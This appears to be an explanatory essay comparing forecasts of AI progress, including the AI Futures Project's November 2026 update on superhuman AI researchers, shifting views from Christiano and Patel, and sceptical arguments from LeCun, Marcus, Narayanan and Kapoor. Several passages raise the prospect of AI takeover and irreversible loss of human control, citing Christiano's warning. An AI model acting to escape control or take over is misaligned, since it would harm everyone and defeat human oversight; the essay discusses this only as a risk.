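The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel a similar question about an earlier date. It asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of past technologies. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24 per cent that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11 per cent that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent for the last category. An intelligence explosion would presumably fall in that category, but human-level machines in huge numbers could also have a very large effect on society.

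All these answers are from before November 2026. The panel's forecasts were starting to look slow while the survey was still open. The median expert expected the best 80 per cent time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before persuaded some experts that recursive self-improvement was closer than they had thought, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the most detailed revision five days later.

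Its forecasts use two milestones, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define roughly as follows:

- **Superhuman AI researcher (SAR).** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI).** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work.

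All the authors now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The group's earlier work shows how such an extrapolation works. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest method has three steps:

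1. Estimate how much AI speeds up coding now. Kokotajlo's median was 2 times, so the gain over working without AI was 1.
2. Estimate the speed-up that an automated coder would provide. He used 20 times, a gain of 19.
3. Assume that the gain doubles at a constant rate, which he put at every five months.

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If AI made coding only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, near the top of the range METR had measured directly, the date would move back a year, to about May 2029. The assumption of steady doubling matters more. If the gain grew by 1 every five months instead of doubling, it would take 90 months to reach 19, and the date would be early 2034.

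In August, taking everything into account, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. SAR is a harder milestone than the automated coder, which implies that Lifland's estimate has moved by more than two years in less than three months.

The November update uses several methods to forecast SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
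|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how productive Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | some time in 2027 |
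| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Most use figures from Anthropic, several of which come from employees' own estimates or from Claude's ratings of its own work. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, more than one of these dates is too early. But most of the simple methods leave out the extra speed that automation would bring, which would make their dates too late.

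The February date in the last row needs particular care because it comes from the extreme end of a model that had just made a bad prediction. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's report that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. They acknowledge that even the most aggressive version of their August model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then forecast SAR using only the small share of the model's runs that matched that speed-up. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date became later.

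A surprise like this can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose a forecaster had fully trusted the 4 per cent figure and thought METR's result ten times as likely if the speed-up was 1.7 or more than if it was lower. That forecaster should put the chance of such a speed-up at about 29 per cent. Nobody had good reason to trust the August model that much, and the authors say their overall forecasts have always relied partly on judgement. But they treat METR's estimate as close to correct, while METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of 1.3 times from all causes. The authors looked for what had gone wrong in the model and reached no strong conclusion. They also published quickly and warned of possible errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main result.

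The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also criticises people for changing their forecasts so much because of one report, when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same trend for months.

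### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, has become much more worried about the next year or two. In 2023, he put the chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around the Sun to collect its energy, at 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". According to thezvi, Christiano said in November, after METR's report, that progress was on course to become very rapid very soon and that AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until safety and security are much better.

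A takeover could happen before an intelligence explosion finished, since AI systems that did most of a company's research could do great damage without being far more intelligent than people. Christiano's warning is about a risk, so an uneventful 2027 would not by itself prove him wrong.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over about three months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

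Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. Models that could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and persistently trying combinations of known ideas may be enough to find one. As an example, he cites an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the Transformer two years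 earlier from ideas already known.

This is a good argument for expecting rapid progress on the parts of AI research where results can be clearly scored. It is weaker for ideas that only a full-scale training run can test, so Patel's dates depend partly on whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale, which is unsettled. The Transformer example is also ambiguous, because somebody still had to recognise which of the many possible combinations was worth developing.

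The view that AI could soon automate its own research has spread beyond bloggers and safety researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that people should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. The 22 authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They could all take this possibility seriously without thinking it likely, so the paper doesn't show how probable each of them considers it.

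### Reasons to expect slower progress or a different path

Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, believes that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, however large they become. He argues that they learn from text, while people and animals learn how the world works mostly by watching it and acting in it. By his estimate, a four-year-old has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large model. With that data, the child learns to pour a drink or clear a table, tasks that are still hard for robots. LeCun wants systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world and use those predictions to plan.

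If LeCun is right, extending present trends will lead to very capable programs that still lack something essential. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* suggests that many researchers share at least part of this view. In the Cybernews poll, more than half thought AGI would require a breakthrough, and 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence would. But the need for a breakthrough would delay an intelligence explosion only if AI couldn't help to find it. AI research takes place largely in text and code, so a language model might help to invent a system that can do physical tasks, such as clearing a table, even if it can't do them itself. LeCun's case against an early explosion is therefore strongest if finding the missing idea takes the kind of judgement that agents have so far lacked in open-ended research.

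Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, argues that neural networks do well on problems similar to those in their training but fail unpredictably on others. He concludes that researchers will have to combine them with systems that reason by explicit rules. If he is right, success in mathematics and programming is a poor guide to performance on other work. METR's finding that models remain weak at designing evaluations supports this view. However, an intelligence explosion might start even with unreliable systems if companies can easily check the results of AI research.

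The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree more with the idea of an intelligence explosion than with any particular date. They regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They say that inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to change how they work are separate stages, each limited in how fast it can go. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. By the same reasoning, a sudden advance inside an AI company would take years to transform medicine or construction, since those fields require trials, permits and trust.

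This argument is persuasive about the economy. It is weaker inside an AI company, which can use a better model in its own research within days without anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the most important economic effects to take decades, so those effects could still fall within fifty years. They disagree with the forecast mainly about whether AI would escape ordinary limits on research and human control at all.

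LeCun and Marcus were still defending their positions in September 2026, when LeCun called language models a dead end for human-level intelligence and Marcus denied that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in 2025. These arguments came before METR's November report, so unlike the forecasts from Patel and the AI Futures Project, they were not made in response to it.

### Who answers, and what a pause would do

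Forecasts also depend on who is asked. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, because it finds respondents through conferences where those companies now publish less. These researchers know the most about unreleased models, but many of them also own shares in their employers and chose their jobs because they believed in rapid progress. Metaculus forecasters choose their own questions, and the members of the AI Futures Project think the subject is urgent enough to work on full time. People with better information also tend to have stronger prior beliefs, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two on the dates they forecast.

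The sources also make different assumptions about politics. AI Impacts asks respondents to suppose that science continues without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The Forecasting Research Institute sets no such condition, so its experts should already have allowed for wars, laws and pauses. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60 per cent chance of arriving in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 30 per cent chance that governments or companies slow development enough to prevent it that year. The overall chance is 42 per cent, and a reader could easily mistake the difference between the two figures for a disagreement about technology.

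Researchers are divided on whether to slow AI development. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34 per cent preferred faster progress over the next five years, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower progress. Alliancy reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, almost 40 per cent wanted slower development of the most powerful models and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. The samples are too different to show a trend, and companies and governments, rather than researchers, decide the pace.

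A temporary pause in training larger models would affect the forecast for 2050 more than the forecast for 2076. If a ten-year pause moved every date in the Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecast back by ten years, the chance of AGI by 2050 would fall from about 40 to 22 per cent, but the chance by 2076 would fall only from about 66 to 61 per cent. The delay could be shorter than the pause if chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, because developers would catch up quickly afterwards. An international ban with no end date could have a far greater effect on the fifty-year forecast, for as long as governments could enforce it.
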